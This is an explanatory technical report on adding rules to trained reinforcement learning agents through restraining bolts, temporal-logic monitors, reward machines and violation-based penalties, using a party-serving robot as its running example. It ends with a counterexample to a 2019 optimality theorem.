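# Adding goals and rewards to a trained reinforcement learning agent

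## What it means to add a goal to a trained agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number, and the task's designer decides which events earn it. Engineers have applied the method to robots, games, inventory management and cloud computing, and they normally choose the reward before training begins. Adding a goal to a trained agent means introducing another aim or rule after the agent has learned to behave according to its original reward.

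A firm might buy a trained robot that does its job, but also want it to follow a house rule that the supplier never considered. The agent before the addition is the *base agent*, and the reward its environment already gives it is the *base reward*. An *add-on* is any process outside the agent that introduces the new goal. When applied to add-ons, the phrase "without retraining" covers several quite different situations, one of which involves a good deal of training.

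### A robot that serves drinks

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a service robot at a party. The robot has the locations of the drinks, snacks and people. It can move, grasp an item and hand it over, and it receives a reward for each delivery.

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes such a task as a loop. At each time step the agent receives a representation of its surroundings, the *state*, and uses it to select an *action*. One step later it receives a reward and enters a new state. For the robot, the state is its own position and those of objects and people, and an action is a move, a grasp or a hand-over. Suppose the reward is 1 when a delivery succeeds and 0 otherwise.

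This arrangement is formally called a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. The agent does not know the transition and reward functions in advance and has to sample them by acting. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the textbook's third chapter, Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement that the state contain everything about the past that affects the future. The party robot will have trouble meeting this requirement.

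An agent tries to collect reward over the long run, and most formulations count later rewards for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The agent maximises the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a delivery on the third step from now counts for 0.81 and a delivery on the sixth step for 0.59.

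An agent's *policy* maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the *action value* or *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), as the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For example, the robot is at the bar with a beer in its gripper, three steps from a child and six from an adult. Counting only this delivery, heading for the child has a Q-value of 0.81 and heading for the adult 0.59, so a well-trained robot takes the beer to the child.

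The agent was trained correctly, since serving the nearest guest, whoever that is, belongs to the best policy for the reward the designers wrote. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a tutorial, notes that discounted problems of this kind always have at least one deterministic policy that achieves the highest value in every state.

### The owner's new rule

The owner now wants every guest to receive exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to receive alcohol. The robot, as designed by De Giacomo and colleagues, could not recognise individual people or remember who had received what. Under the base reward, it could only learn to bring one item to any person by the shortest path.

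The new rule therefore requires more than a new reward. A robot holding a glass of juice beside a guest is in the same state whether or not she has already had a drink, so its policy gives the same action, or the same action probabilities, in both cases. No policy based only on those states can reliably serve her once and then move on. A *monitor* can supply the missing history. It is an add-on that observes the world through its own sensors, records how far the rule has been fulfilled or broken (the *monitor state*), and gives the agent that record as an additional input. It also provides an *extra reward*, positive or negative, on top of the base reward.

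### Why a frozen policy ignores new rewards

Suppose the owner skips the extra input and tries the simplest fix, which is to add a second source of reward that gives −5 whenever a minor receives a beer. The robot's training is over and its policy is *frozen*, meaning that its parameters no longer change, so it keeps bringing beer to the child despite the penalty.

The policy takes a state as input and outputs an action. It does not take reward as an input. Sutton and Barto write in their textbook's *Introduction* that the policy "alone is sufficient to determine behavior" and that the reward signal is the primary basis for altering the policy. If nothing can alter the policy any more, the reward cannot affect the agent's behavior.

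A little arithmetic makes this concrete. Q-learning, a common algorithm, keeps an estimate of each Q-value and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. In this example, the trained agent's estimate for handing a beer to the guest at the child's table is 1, α is 0.1, and the delivery ends the episode, so there are no later rewards to count. With the penalty, the reward for the delivery is 1 − 5 = −4. The estimate falls to 0.5 after one such delivery, to 0.05 after two, and below zero after three, so the robot then does better to keep the beer. Freezing the agent is equivalent to setting α to zero, which leaves the estimate at 1 however often the robot receives the −5 penalty.

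The same holds for agents built on neural networks. Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) describes a simple form of training in which the model acts through a number of episodes, a reward function scores the actions, and an optimisation procedure changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. The reward is used only for scoring, and it affects the model only through the changes to its parameters. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues similarly that reward mainly reinforces the computations that led to it. His wider claim, that trained agents will not come to value reward for its own sake, is contested, but the point about frozen policies does not depend on it. A later note limits his essay to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan ahead.

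In the discussion under *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, one reader objected that many popular algorithms also train a value function, a part of the agent that does use the rewards directly. Ringer replied that it does so during the update, not while the policy is choosing actions. Their disagreement doesn't affect a frozen policy, which gets no more updates.

Some trained agents can respond to a new reward without further training. These agents plan: they use a model of the environment to predict the results of each action, then compare them. If the planner scores those results with a reward function that the owner can edit, adding a reward of −5 for serving beer to minors takes effect at the next decision. If it instead scores them with a trained network, that network still reflects the old reward, and adding the −5 doesn't change its scores.

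The remaining exception is an agent that takes reward as an input. Decision Transformers learn from recorded episodes to produce the actions that go with a stated amount of future reward, so an operator can change the agent's behaviour by specifying a high score instead of a low one. But the training data determines what the score means. For a party robot of this type trained only on deliveries, a high score would correspond to many deliveries and would have no learned connection to anyone's age.

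An extra reward can affect a trained agent through learning, planning, or an input that the agent was trained to follow. Anyone who proposes to add a goal by sending a reward should be able to say which of these they are relying on.

### What the owner has access to

*A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) reviews the ways outside information can reach a reinforcement learning agent. The information can alter the reward, the state or internal settings such as the learning rate, or it can intervene when the agent selects an action. It can arrive before, during or after training. Most of the work reviewed tries to make an agent learn its original task faster rather than impose a rule on it, but the entry points are the same for both purposes. The owner of a finished robot can use only the entry points that the supplier left accessible.

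**The agent can go on learning.** The owner attaches the monitor and lets the robot practise, in a simulator or in the world, until it does well on the combined reward. This *continued learning* is retraining in the ordinary sense, though nobody has to redesign the agent or rewrite its base reward. The learning algorithm stays the same, but the state gains an input and the robot learns a new policy.

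The robot has to serve some beer to minors to learn from the penalty, which is a good reason to train it in a simulator. It may also learn something narrower than the rule. Ringer describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a game called CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran right, because going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training. De Giacomo and colleagues seated their simulated guests at fixed tables, and their robot cannot sense age, so it could satisfy the rule by learning which table not to bring beer to. It would then probably break the rule if the guests swapped seats.

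**The policy is frozen, but the owner can read its action probabilities.** At the bar, the robot's policy might give 0.7 to carrying the beer to the child, 0.2 to carrying it to the adult and 0.1 to waiting. An *action mask* (also known as a shield) removes the forbidden action before the robot chooses. The other two probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, become roughly 0.67 and 0.33. The robot's behaviour changes although it has learned nothing, so "without retraining" is accurate here. If the owner can see only the chosen action, they can still block it but cannot tell which action the policy ranked next.

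Blocking actions works better for the ban on alcohol than for the duty to serve everyone. Suppose the nearest guest already has her drink. The mask can stop the robot from handing her another, but the robot's state does not show that she has been served, so the policy may keep steering back to her instead of serving someone across the room. To pursue a goal over many steps, an add-on usually needs to estimate what each action leads to, and it may have to learn that estimate. Residual Q-learning, for instance, learns values for the added goal while the base policy stays fixed.

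In *Residual Compliant Policy* (2026), researchers trained a robot policy on human demonstrations, froze it, and then trained a small second policy in simulation to correct it. The second policy only shifts the target position of the robot's movement, while the frozen one still controls orientation and stiffness. The second policy's output layer starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the old behaviour. The corrections act on the robot's movements and don't require action probabilities. The aim was to make the robot more robust to unfamiliar conditions, not to give it a new goal, but an owner with a frozen policy faces the same split between a fixed policy and a trained correction. The base policy was not retrained, but the complete system still needed training.

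**The agent was trained in advance to accept new goals.** In this case, the goal is an input to the policy. Suppose the supplier trained the robot on thousands of parties, each with a different house rule, and gave the policy the current rule along with the positions of guests and glasses. The owner can then state a new rule and expect it to take effect at once, without further training. How well this works depends on the range of rules used in training. A robot trained on rules about who may have what may do nothing sensible with a rule about the order in which to serve people.

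Adding a goal to a trained agent takes further training as well as a new input. In *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020), the agent needs only one additional variable, such as an integer, to receive the monitor state, and that variable can accommodate any rule. But the agent must learn with a particular rule before its policy can use the integer.

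### Where the restraining bolt came from

A *restraining bolt* is a monitor whose rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. De Giacomo, Iocchi, Favorito and Patrizi, of Sapienza University of Rome, described it in a 2019 paper for a conference on automated planning and again in a shorter 2020 paper. They took the name from *Star Wars*, where a droid's owner attaches a restraining bolt to limit what the droid can do.

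De Giacomo and colleagues considered an authority that wants to impose rules on an agent someone else has built. The robot's designers described the world in terms of positions and objects, while the authority thinks about who is under age and who has already eaten. A traditional approach would require someone to specify how one description translates into the other, and De Giacomo and colleagues wanted to avoid that work. Their bolt senses the facts that its rules mention and treats the agent essentially as a black box, requiring only the rough size of the base rewards so that it can scale its own. The agent does not receive those facts, only the monitor state and the extra reward. No translation is needed because the robot acts in the same world that the bolt observes. One advantage of this separation is that bolts can be reused across agents and swapped on a single agent.

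The real restraining bolt does not work as soon as it is fitted, as the fictional one does. De Giacomo and colleagues state that, once the bolt is attached, the agent uses the same reinforcement learning algorithm "to learn a new policy". The method in their 2020 paper turns each rule into an automaton that tracks it, then applies reinforcement learning. They assume that the agent learns in simulation before it acts in the real world, and they describe no step that carries the old policy over into the new one. The restraining bolt is therefore a form of continued learning. It does not change the agent's design or base reward, but it replaces the agent's behaviour through training.

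The bolt also does not strictly restrain the agent. The method aims for conformity "as much as possible" but does not guarantee compliance during or after training, partly because an authority can write rules that the agent cannot obey. Proving that the party robot will never hand a beer to a minor would require a model of how the robot's actions change the facts that the bolt senses, which the design otherwise lets users do without.

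## Writing the extra goal as a rule a monitor can track

The party robot's owner can state the house rule in a sentence, but must put it in a form that a monitoring program can check after every step. For the restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues, the owner first chooses the facts the rule depends on and writes the rule as a formula about them. Software then translates the formula into an automaton, and the owner attaches a reward to some of its states.

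### Choosing the fluents

A *fluent* is a fact that is true or false at each moment and that the monitor can sense, such as "this guest is receiving a drink". For the party rule, the bolt uses each guest's identity, age and the items they have received. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest a commercial face-recognition service as one source for this information. They also wrote a rule for Breakout, a video game in which a ball knocks out bricks, that required the agent to clear the columns from left to right. The agent's own inputs were the paddle's position and the ball's position and direction. The bolt had a fluent for each brick, which was true while the brick was still there.

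The owner could treat "a minor is receiving alcohol" as a single fluent, or combine "this guest is under age" with "this guest is receiving an alcoholic drink". Separate fluents take more work to sense, but other rules can use them too. Either way, the formula doesn't specify whether a shandy counts as alcoholic, so whoever sets up the sensor decides. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) notes that real systems of norms can contain such "counts-as" relations, and that reinforcement learning researchers have given them little thought.

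Cipollone (2020), in *Symbol Grounding in Deep Reinforcement Learning agents for non-Markovian rewards*, calls the step from sensor data to fluents *grounding*. Grounding can be hard when the data are camera images or video game frames. The rest of the procedure assumes the fluents are correct.

### Stating the rule in LTLf

A *trace* is the record of which fluents were true at each step of an episode. *Linear temporal logic on finite traces*, or LTLf, is a language for statements about traces. It has the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), plus operators for time. In the examples below, *drink* is true at the step when the robot hands one particular guest a drink, and *snack* is true at the step when it hands the same guest a snack.

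| Operator | Plain meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ◯p (next) | There is a next step, and p is true then. | ◯snack: the guest gets a snack at the next step. |
| p U q (until) | q becomes true now or later, and p is true at every step before that. | ¬snack U drink: the guest gets a drink, and no snack before it. |
| ◇p (eventually) | p is true now or at some later step. | ◇drink: the guest gets a drink at some point. |
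| □p (always) | p is true now and at every later step. | □¬snack: the guest never gets a snack. |

De Giacomo and colleagues used "until" in a rule for Sapientino, an educational game in which a small robot beeps on coloured cells. Their formula begins by requiring that the robot not beep until it is on a cell of the first colour. They give the party rule only in words, but for a single guest it could look like this, with *alcohol* true when the robot hands the guest an alcoholic drink:

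◇drink ∧ □(drink → ¬◯◇drink)
∧ ◇snack ∧ □(snack → ¬◯◇snack)
∧ □¬(minor ∧ alcohol)

The first line requires the guest to have a drink at some point and none from the next step on. The second line does the same for snacks, and the third bans alcohol for minors. For several guests, the owner writes these lines once per guest and joins them with "and".

LTLf describes runs that end, as a party does, whereas the older logic LTL describes runs that never end. Having a last step changes what formulas mean. In LTL, □◇p requires p to be true infinitely often, but Cipollone points out that on a finite trace it only requires p to be true at the last step. The last step can also cause problems for the party rule. An owner might write the ban on second drinks as □(drink → ◯□¬drink), "after a drink, from the next step on, never a drink". If the robot serves the drink on the last step, the formula is false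 because ◯ requires a next step, so the robot fails for a correct delivery. The version above avoids this problem by putting the "not" in front of ◯.

### What LDLf adds

LTLf cannot express some simple rules. Suppose the bar sends out drinks in pairs, so the owner wants the robot to have delivered an even number of them by the end of the evening. LTLf cannot express this rule if the total has no upper limit. Regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text, can. However, *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) notes that they lack a direct way to express "not" or "and". A regular expression for "one drink and one snack for each guest" would have to spell out the possible orders of delivery, and there are already 24 for two guests.

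*Linear dynamic logic on finite traces*, or LDLf, merges the two languages, as *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) explains. In LDLf, ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch of steps starting now matches the pattern ρ and that φ is true after it. [ρ]φ means that φ is true after every stretch that matches. If *drink* now stands for a delivery to any guest, the rule about pairs becomes

⟨((¬drink)\*; drink; (¬drink)\*; drink)\*; (¬drink)\*⟩ End

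where the semicolon means "followed by", the star means "any number of times, including none", and End is true once no steps are left.

LDLf is also easier to get wrong. Someone who wants "p is always true" might write [true\*]p. Cipollone shows that no trace can satisfy this formula, because it demands p even after the final step, when nothing can be true any more. The correct version is [true\*](p ∨ End). Software can catch this mistake by testing whether any trace satisfies the formula. It is worth running this test before attaching a monitor, though it doesn't check whether the robot is physically able to obey. *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (Smith and Vardi, 2021) proposes a variant in which formulas can directly contain small automata, and shows that the test is in the same complexity class for this variant as for LTL.

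### The automaton for the party rule

An *automaton* has a finite number of states and is in exactly one of them at a time. After each step, it moves to its next state based on which fluents were true. When it is in an *accepting* state, the trace so far satisfies the rule.

For one guest, the party rule needs four states to track progress: nothing yet, drink only, snack only, and both. The automaton starts in "nothing yet", and "both" is its only accepting state. A second drink, a second snack or alcohol for a minor leads to a fifth state, failure, which the automaton can never leave. The alcohol ban adds no progress states, since the monitor can detect the guest's age and the type of drink at the hand-over. If the monitor could check ages only at the door, the automaton would need more states to record them.

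De Giacomo and colleagues do not give the size of their party automaton, but it can be calculated. Each guest has four states, which can occur in any combination with the other guests' states, and there is one shared failure state. The automaton therefore has 4ⁿ + 1 states for n guests: 17 for the two in their experiment, 1,025 for five and 1,048,577 for ten.

De Giacomo and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the automaton can be *doubly* exponential in the length of the formula. The two exponentials come from two steps in the translation that Cipollone describes. The software first builds an *alternating* automaton, which grows only in proportion to the formula but can be in several states at once. Turning it into an automaton that follows one state at a time, with a choice of next states, can take exponentially more states. Removing the choices can take exponentially more again. An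 alternating automaton with 5 states could lead to one with 2⁵ = 32 states and then to one with 2³², or about 4.3 billion. The automaton for the party formula is only singly exponential, because each guest adds the same few lines to the formula and makes the automaton four times larger.

A million states can be stored compactly as yes-or-no flags. Ten guests need two flags each, plus one for failure, for a total of 21. When the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formula, the number of flags can still grow exponentially.

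The owner could instead give every guest a separate formula. Ten automata with five states each have only 50 states in total, which a computer can easily build and store. The number of possible combinations rises to 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, because each guest's rule can now fail independently, but the monitor records whose rule the robot broke. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, also use one automaton per norm and note that the combined state space still grows exponentially with the number of norms. The monitor still needs little computation, with one table lookup per automaton at each step. The growth makes learning harder for the agent, which has to learn how to act in all these situations.

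### Attaching rewards to states

In the restraining bolt, each formula has one reward, which the agent receives after every step that leaves the formula's automaton in an accepting state. This works well for the combined party rule because the automaton accepts only when every guest has both items, and De Giacomo and colleagues end the episode at that point. With one formula per guest, the robot would keep receiving the reward for the first guest at every step while it served the others.

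They handle such cases with a special fluent called *Done*, which becomes true when the episode reaches its final situation. If the owner adds "∧ ◇Done" to a formula, the automaton cannot accept before the end of the episode, and the bolt gives its reward once.

### Compliance and violation

Rules that only forbid something are also hard to reward well, because they hold before the agent has done anything. The automaton for □¬(minor ∧ alcohol), for example, starts in an accepting state. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, show that the same happens with any norm that applies only under a condition. "Whenever β is true, α must be true" becomes □(β → α), whose automaton stays in an accepting state as long as β stays false. At a party without minors, a bolt that rewards the robot for satisfying the alcohol rule would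 reward it at every step even though the rule never applied, which can teach an agent to stall.

□(β → α) is a *compliance specification*, a formula that is true when the agent has kept to the norm. Neufeld and colleagues negate it to get a *violation specification*, ◇(β ∧ ¬α), "at some point β was true and α was not", and attach a penalty to that instead. Logically, little has changed. The two formulas have the same automaton with the accepting and non-accepting states swapped. But now the monitor sends nothing until the agent breaks the norm. The same recipe covers norms with deadlines, written δ in this table:

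| Norm | Party example | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| When β is true, α must be true | A minor who gets a drink gets a soft one. | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) |
| From β on, α must stay true until δ | From the start of the speech, the robot stands still until it ends. | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
| After β, α must become true before δ | A guest who asks for water gets it before the music stops. | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

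A violation specification has the form "at some point the agent breaks the norm", so it stays true forever after the first violation. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. It returns to its start state or, for norms of the "must stay true" type, to the state it was in just before the violation. They tested the method in a game where a merchant gathers wood and ore to sell at a market and should avoid dangerous areas. The map forced the merchant through one dangerous area. Without the reset, they write, the merchant would have had no reason to avoid a second, because it would have been punished either way.

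They let formulas mention the agent's actions as well as the state of the world. In the merchant game, "do not extract wood" is a norm about an action. Its exception, "unless you have none", has its own formula, with a reward that exactly cancels the norm's penalty.

LTLf can describe when someone has broken a norm, but no LTLf formula means "α is obligatory". An obligation stays in force when someone breaks it, and breaking it can create new obligations. For example, suppose no minor may have beer, and if one gets a beer anyway, the robot must take it back. Philosophers call the second duty *contrary-to-duty*. If the owner joins both duties into one formula with "and", the first beer served to a minor makes the whole formula false, and taking the beer back can't make it true again. If the owner instead writes two violation specifications, each with its own penalty, a robot that has already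 broken the ban gets a second penalty if it leaves the beer with the minor.

Separate formulas can partly contradict each other. In the version of Pac-Man used in the 2026 paper by Neufeld and colleagues, the agent must not eat ghosts but must also eat one before its score reaches 100. To score more than that, it has to break one of the two norms, and the size of the penalties determines which. So the logic describes the individual violations, while the penalty sizes encode much of what makes a set of norms a system, such as priorities and exceptions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* calls LTL ideal for straightforward safety constraints and less suited to legal or ethical norms. That seems fair, though the violation-based bolts have since narrowed the gap.

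### Drawing the automaton by hand

Instead of writing a formula, an owner can specify the reward function as a finite state machine, as Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) proposed in *Reward Machines*. A *reward machine* outputs a reward as it moves between states, so a single machine can give 1 for the first drink, 1 for the first snack and −5 for a second drink. A restraining bolt would need several formulas to do this. Reward machines can express loops, sequences and conditionals. They are as expressive as regular expressions and LDLf, and more expressive than LTLf.

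Toro Icarte and Klassen mainly wanted to help agents learn faster by showing them the structure of the reward function. Some of their methods, such as splitting the task into parts, change how the agent learns. The owner of a finished robot may not be able to change how it learns, but can still use the reward machine as a monitor.

Nobody could draw the party rule's million states, but a programmer can keep two flags per guest and write the transitions in a few lines of code. De Giacomo and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about this rule when they argue that finding the right states by hand is "virtually impossible" except in very simple cases. Their argument is stronger for rules with several interacting deadlines, where it is hard to see what the monitor has to track. At best, a formula is doubly exponentially shorter than the equivalent machine.

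How to check the rule depends on who is available. Anyone who can follow a flow chart can check a machine with five states. A formula needs a reader trained in logic, and even trained readers should probably be careful, given the trap with the last step. An owner who can read neither can still describe a dozen short parties, say which ones followed the rule, and have someone run them through the monitor.

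### Rules on a different time scale

The rule "after a guest's drink, the next delivery must be that guest's snack" is awkward to write in LTLf if the robot's control program takes ten steps a second, because "next" then means the next tenth of a second. *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi, 2024) adds a *clock* between the sensors and the monitor. The clock, itself an automaton or a formula, picks out the steps that matter to the rule, and the monitor ignores the rest. If the clock ticks only when the robot hands something over, "next" means the next delivery.

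Their example shows how much this saves. Take the rule ◯p with a clock that ticks whenever q is true. The equivalent formula without a clock is

¬q U (q ∧ ◯(¬q U (p ∧ q)))

Nobody has to write out the longer formula, because software can combine the clock and a reward machine into one larger machine in polynomial time. A clock written in LTLf is convenient but adds no expressive power. A clock that ticks on every second step, another of the paper's examples, needs LDLf or an automaton.

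This clock doesn't measure time. The rule "No guest waits more than ten minutes for a drink" does require measuring time, and at ten steps a second a plain automaton would have to count up to 6,000. The owner could connect a watch and let the clock tick once a minute, but the monitor would then miss any delivery made between ticks, so the clock has to tick on deliveries as well. Other logics can express durations directly. *Computational methods for Dynamic Answer Set Programming* (2025) mentions translations from metric temporal logic, in which formulas can contain time limits, into *timed automata*, which track elapsed time as well as their state. The restraining bolt as published works with ordinary automata, so it would need an extension to handle a rule with a time limit.

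### Learning the monitor from examples

Sometimes the owner can recognise a good evening but can't say what makes it good. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) trains a monitor from scores for whole episodes. The monitor is an LSTM, a neural network that carries a set of numbers from step to step as its memory, and it predicts a reward at each step. Training adjusts the network until its predicted rewards for an episode add up to the episode's score. The trained network then replaces both the automaton and its rewards, because the agent receives the predicted reward and also gets the network's memory as extra state.

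In one of Early and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to fetch a key before a treasure had any value, but its state contained only its position. In another, the treasure's value grew with the time the agent had spent in a charging zone. An automaton could track that time only in coarse steps, so a network's memory suits this kind of gradual quantity better. They report that agents trained with the learned monitors performed as well as, and sometimes better than, agents with direct access to the true hidden state and rewards.

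The scores came from a program that knew the correct reward function, because experiments with people are expensive. It is therefore unclear how well the method would work with scores from real party hosts. The network's only inputs were the agent's own states and actions. The robot's movements don't indicate a guest's age, so a learned monitor for the party rule would also need the fluents as inputs.

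People can't read a trained network like a formula. Early and colleagues limited the memory to two numbers so that they could plot it and see what the network had learned, which was possible because they already knew that two were enough. Other researchers have tried to learn the automaton itself, which a person can inspect. Methods for inferring a reward machine and a policy together date back to at least 2020, and *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses labels that contain errors. If the owner already knows the rule, as at the party, writing it down still takes less work than collecting scored evenings.

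## Merging the monitor's signals with the environment's

Once its automaton is built, a monitor must still pass its output to the agent, which already receives a state and a reward from its environment. The restraining bolt appends the monitor's state to the agent's own state and adds the two rewards. This worked in experiments by De Giacomo and colleagues, but there is a gap in their 2019 proof that an ordinary learning algorithm needs nothing more to find the best policy.

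### One time step

Suppose the party robot is at a guest's table with a glass of juice. The guest has had nothing yet, and the robot hands over the glass.

1. The world changes. The guest now has the juice and the robot's gripper is empty.
2. The robot and the monitor each sense their own part of the new situation. The robot detects its position and the empty gripper. The monitor detects that this guest is receiving a drink and that the drink is not alcoholic.
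3. The monitor's automaton moves from "nothing yet" to "drink only".
4. The monitor sends the robot a code for "drink only" and an extra reward of 0, because this state is not accepting.
5. The environment sends the base reward of 1 for a delivery. The robot now has the pair ("drink only", own state) and a total reward of 1, which it uses to learn and to choose its next action.

If the robot later returns to the same guest with a second glass, the monitor is in a different state, so the robot can learn to act differently.

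De Giacomo and colleagues built this loop from three separate programs: a simulator, the bolt and the learning agent. The simulator sends its current state to the bolt and the agent, and each picks out its own features. The simulator also sends the base reward to the agent.

For a bolt with m formulas, let Q₁ to Qₘ be the sets of states of their automata and S the set of the agent's own states. The enlarged state space is

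S_new = Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S

which contains every combination of automaton states and agent states. The combined rule for two guests has 17 monitor states, so a robot with 500 states of its own would have 8,500 after the merger. When action a takes the agent from s to s′, and each automaton i moves to state qᵢ′, the summed reward is

R_new = R(s, a, s′) + Σ rᵢ

where R is the base reward, rᵢ is the reward attached to formula i, and the sum includes only the formulas whose qᵢ′ is accepting.

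An agent that stores its Q-values in a table only needs a larger table. In principle, the owner could copy the trained table once for each monitor state, so that learning starts from the old behaviour.

Merging the signals is harder when the agent uses a neural network. Cipollone fitted a bolt to a network that plays Atari video games from four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. He argues that if the monitor state were added as one more number, the network would give it far too little weight. A separate network for each monitor state would solve this but waste memory, and the networks for rarely visited states would get little training. In his design, the monitor states share every layer of one network except the last, which has a column of action values for each monitor state. The agent uses the column for the current monitor state.

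His light switch example shows why the columns matter. The rule is to turn the light on and then off again, exactly once. The agent sees the same picture of a dark room at the start and at the end, but it should press the switch the first time and leave it alone the second.

### Why the reward is not enough

A corridor with three cells shows that an agent needs the monitor state as well as the reward. Cell A is on the left, cell B is on the right, and the agent starts in the middle. It moves one cell at a time, and its own state is its current cell. The rule is to visit A and then B, written ◇(A ∧ ◇B), and the monitor gives a reward when the agent has done so.

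Without the monitor state, an agent following a fixed rule based on position has to leave the middle cell in the same direction every time. If it goes left, it can return from A to the middle but then goes left again, so it never reaches B. If it goes right, it never reaches A. A larger reward makes no difference because neither policy earns it.

The agent could also go left or right from the middle at random, with equal probability. It would then take an average of three moves to reach A, one to return to the middle and three more to reach B. The total averages seven moves but has no upper limit.

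One bit of monitor state solves the problem. The bit is 0 until the agent has visited A, and 1 afterwards. The agent then goes left in (0, middle) and right in both (1, A) and (1, middle), which completes the rule in three moves, the fewest possible under any policy.

### The 2019 theorem

In the corridor, the monitor bit and the agent's position together contain everything the agent needs. According to the main theorem in the 2019 paper, which generalises this, learning with a restraining bolt reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning on the enlarged state, and the agent can learn an optimal policy for the combined reward. A policy that uses only the current monitor state and agent state can do as well as any policy that uses the whole history of both.

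The proof begins with an imaginary agent that receives the automaton states q, its own state s and the fluents ℓ. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi had shown in 2018 that rewards defined by temporal formulas become ordinary Markov rewards once the state includes the automaton states, so this agent faces a normal Markov decision process. The proof must then remove ℓ, which the real agent never receives.

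To do this, De Giacomo and colleagues try to show that the value of a state is the same whatever the fluents are. They use the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the reward on the next step and the value of the state that follows:

v(q, s, ℓ) = Σ P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) [ R_new + γ v(q′, s′, ℓ′) ]

The sum is over all possible next states, a is the action the policy chooses, and P is the probability of each outcome. R_new does not depend on ℓ, which leaves only P. De Giacomo and colleagues note that q′ can be worked out from q and the *next* fluents ℓ′, without the current fluents ℓ. They conclude that

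P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a)

The remark about q′ is correct, but the equation does not follow from it, because the current fluents can still affect the next ones. For example, a guest who is underage now will also be underage at the next step. The equation holds only if, given q, s and a, the next fluents and the agent's next state are independent of the current fluents. The paper does not state this condition, and its definition of the transition probabilities allows the next fluents to depend on the current ones.

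A slightly weaker condition would also be enough, in which the fluents may influence each other as long as they don't change the probabilities of the monitor's next state or the agent's own next state. The party experiment plausibly meets this condition because its guests had fixed tables. If the guest at a given table has the same age in every episode, the robot's own state already determines what will happen when it hands over a beer. If guests swapped seats between parties, the condition would fail and the theorem would not apply.

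### A counterexample

The following counterexample is original to this report. Before each episode, someone tosses a coin out of the agent's sight and leaves it as it fell until the episode ends. The agent has two buttons. If the coin shows heads, the left button lights a lamp, and if it shows tails, the right button does. The rule is that the lamp must light at some point. Only the monitor senses the coin and lamp fluents, and the agent's own state never changes.

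The automaton for this rule has two states, "not yet" and "done". Before its first press, the agent receives "not yet" and its own state, which never changes, so it receives the same input after pressing the wrong button. A policy that always makes the same choice for the same input keeps pressing that button, so it fulfils the rule in only half the episodes, however many tries it gets. An agent that remembers its first failure switches buttons and always succeeds by the second try. An agent that chooses at random each time has a 75% chance of succeeding within two tries.

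The agent with a memory does better than any policy based on the current pair alone, and it uses only the history that the paper's definition of the problem allows, so the theorem is false as stated. The example does not depend on a random starting state, because the result is the same if the coin lands during the first press.

In this case, the faulty equation is the one that leaves out the coin. The left button works with probability 1 if the coin shows heads and 0 if it shows tails. Leaving out the coin replaces both probabilities with ½, which is correct for the first press. But after the left button has failed once, the probability that it will work is 0.

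The problem arises because an automaton built from a rule records only enough to judge whether the agent has followed the rule, and the agent may need to know more than that to follow it. The owner could fix this case by giving the monitor an extra state for "the left button has failed" or by letting it pass on the coin. An agent with its own memory, such as a recurrent neural network, could also learn to switch buttons.

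Even the Breakout experiment in the 2019 paper appears to break the condition. The ball bounces off bricks but flies through gaps, and the agent does not receive the bricks' positions. The monitor state doesn't reveal every brick either, because it only has to record how many columns are complete to track the left-to-right rule. The ball's path therefore depends on hidden fluents. The agents learned the rule anyway. Breaking the condition removes the guarantee of an optimal policy, but an agent may still find a good one.

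### Whether later papers state the condition

The shorter 2020 paper by De Giacomo and colleagues repeats the theorem without the condition and refers to the 2019 paper for the proof. Cipollone gives his own account in his thesis of the same year, where he correctly argues that the rewards don't depend on the fluents once the monitor state and the agent's own state are given. He adds that a formal proof would also have to show this for the *values* of states, but he doesn't supply that step, and it fails in the coin example.

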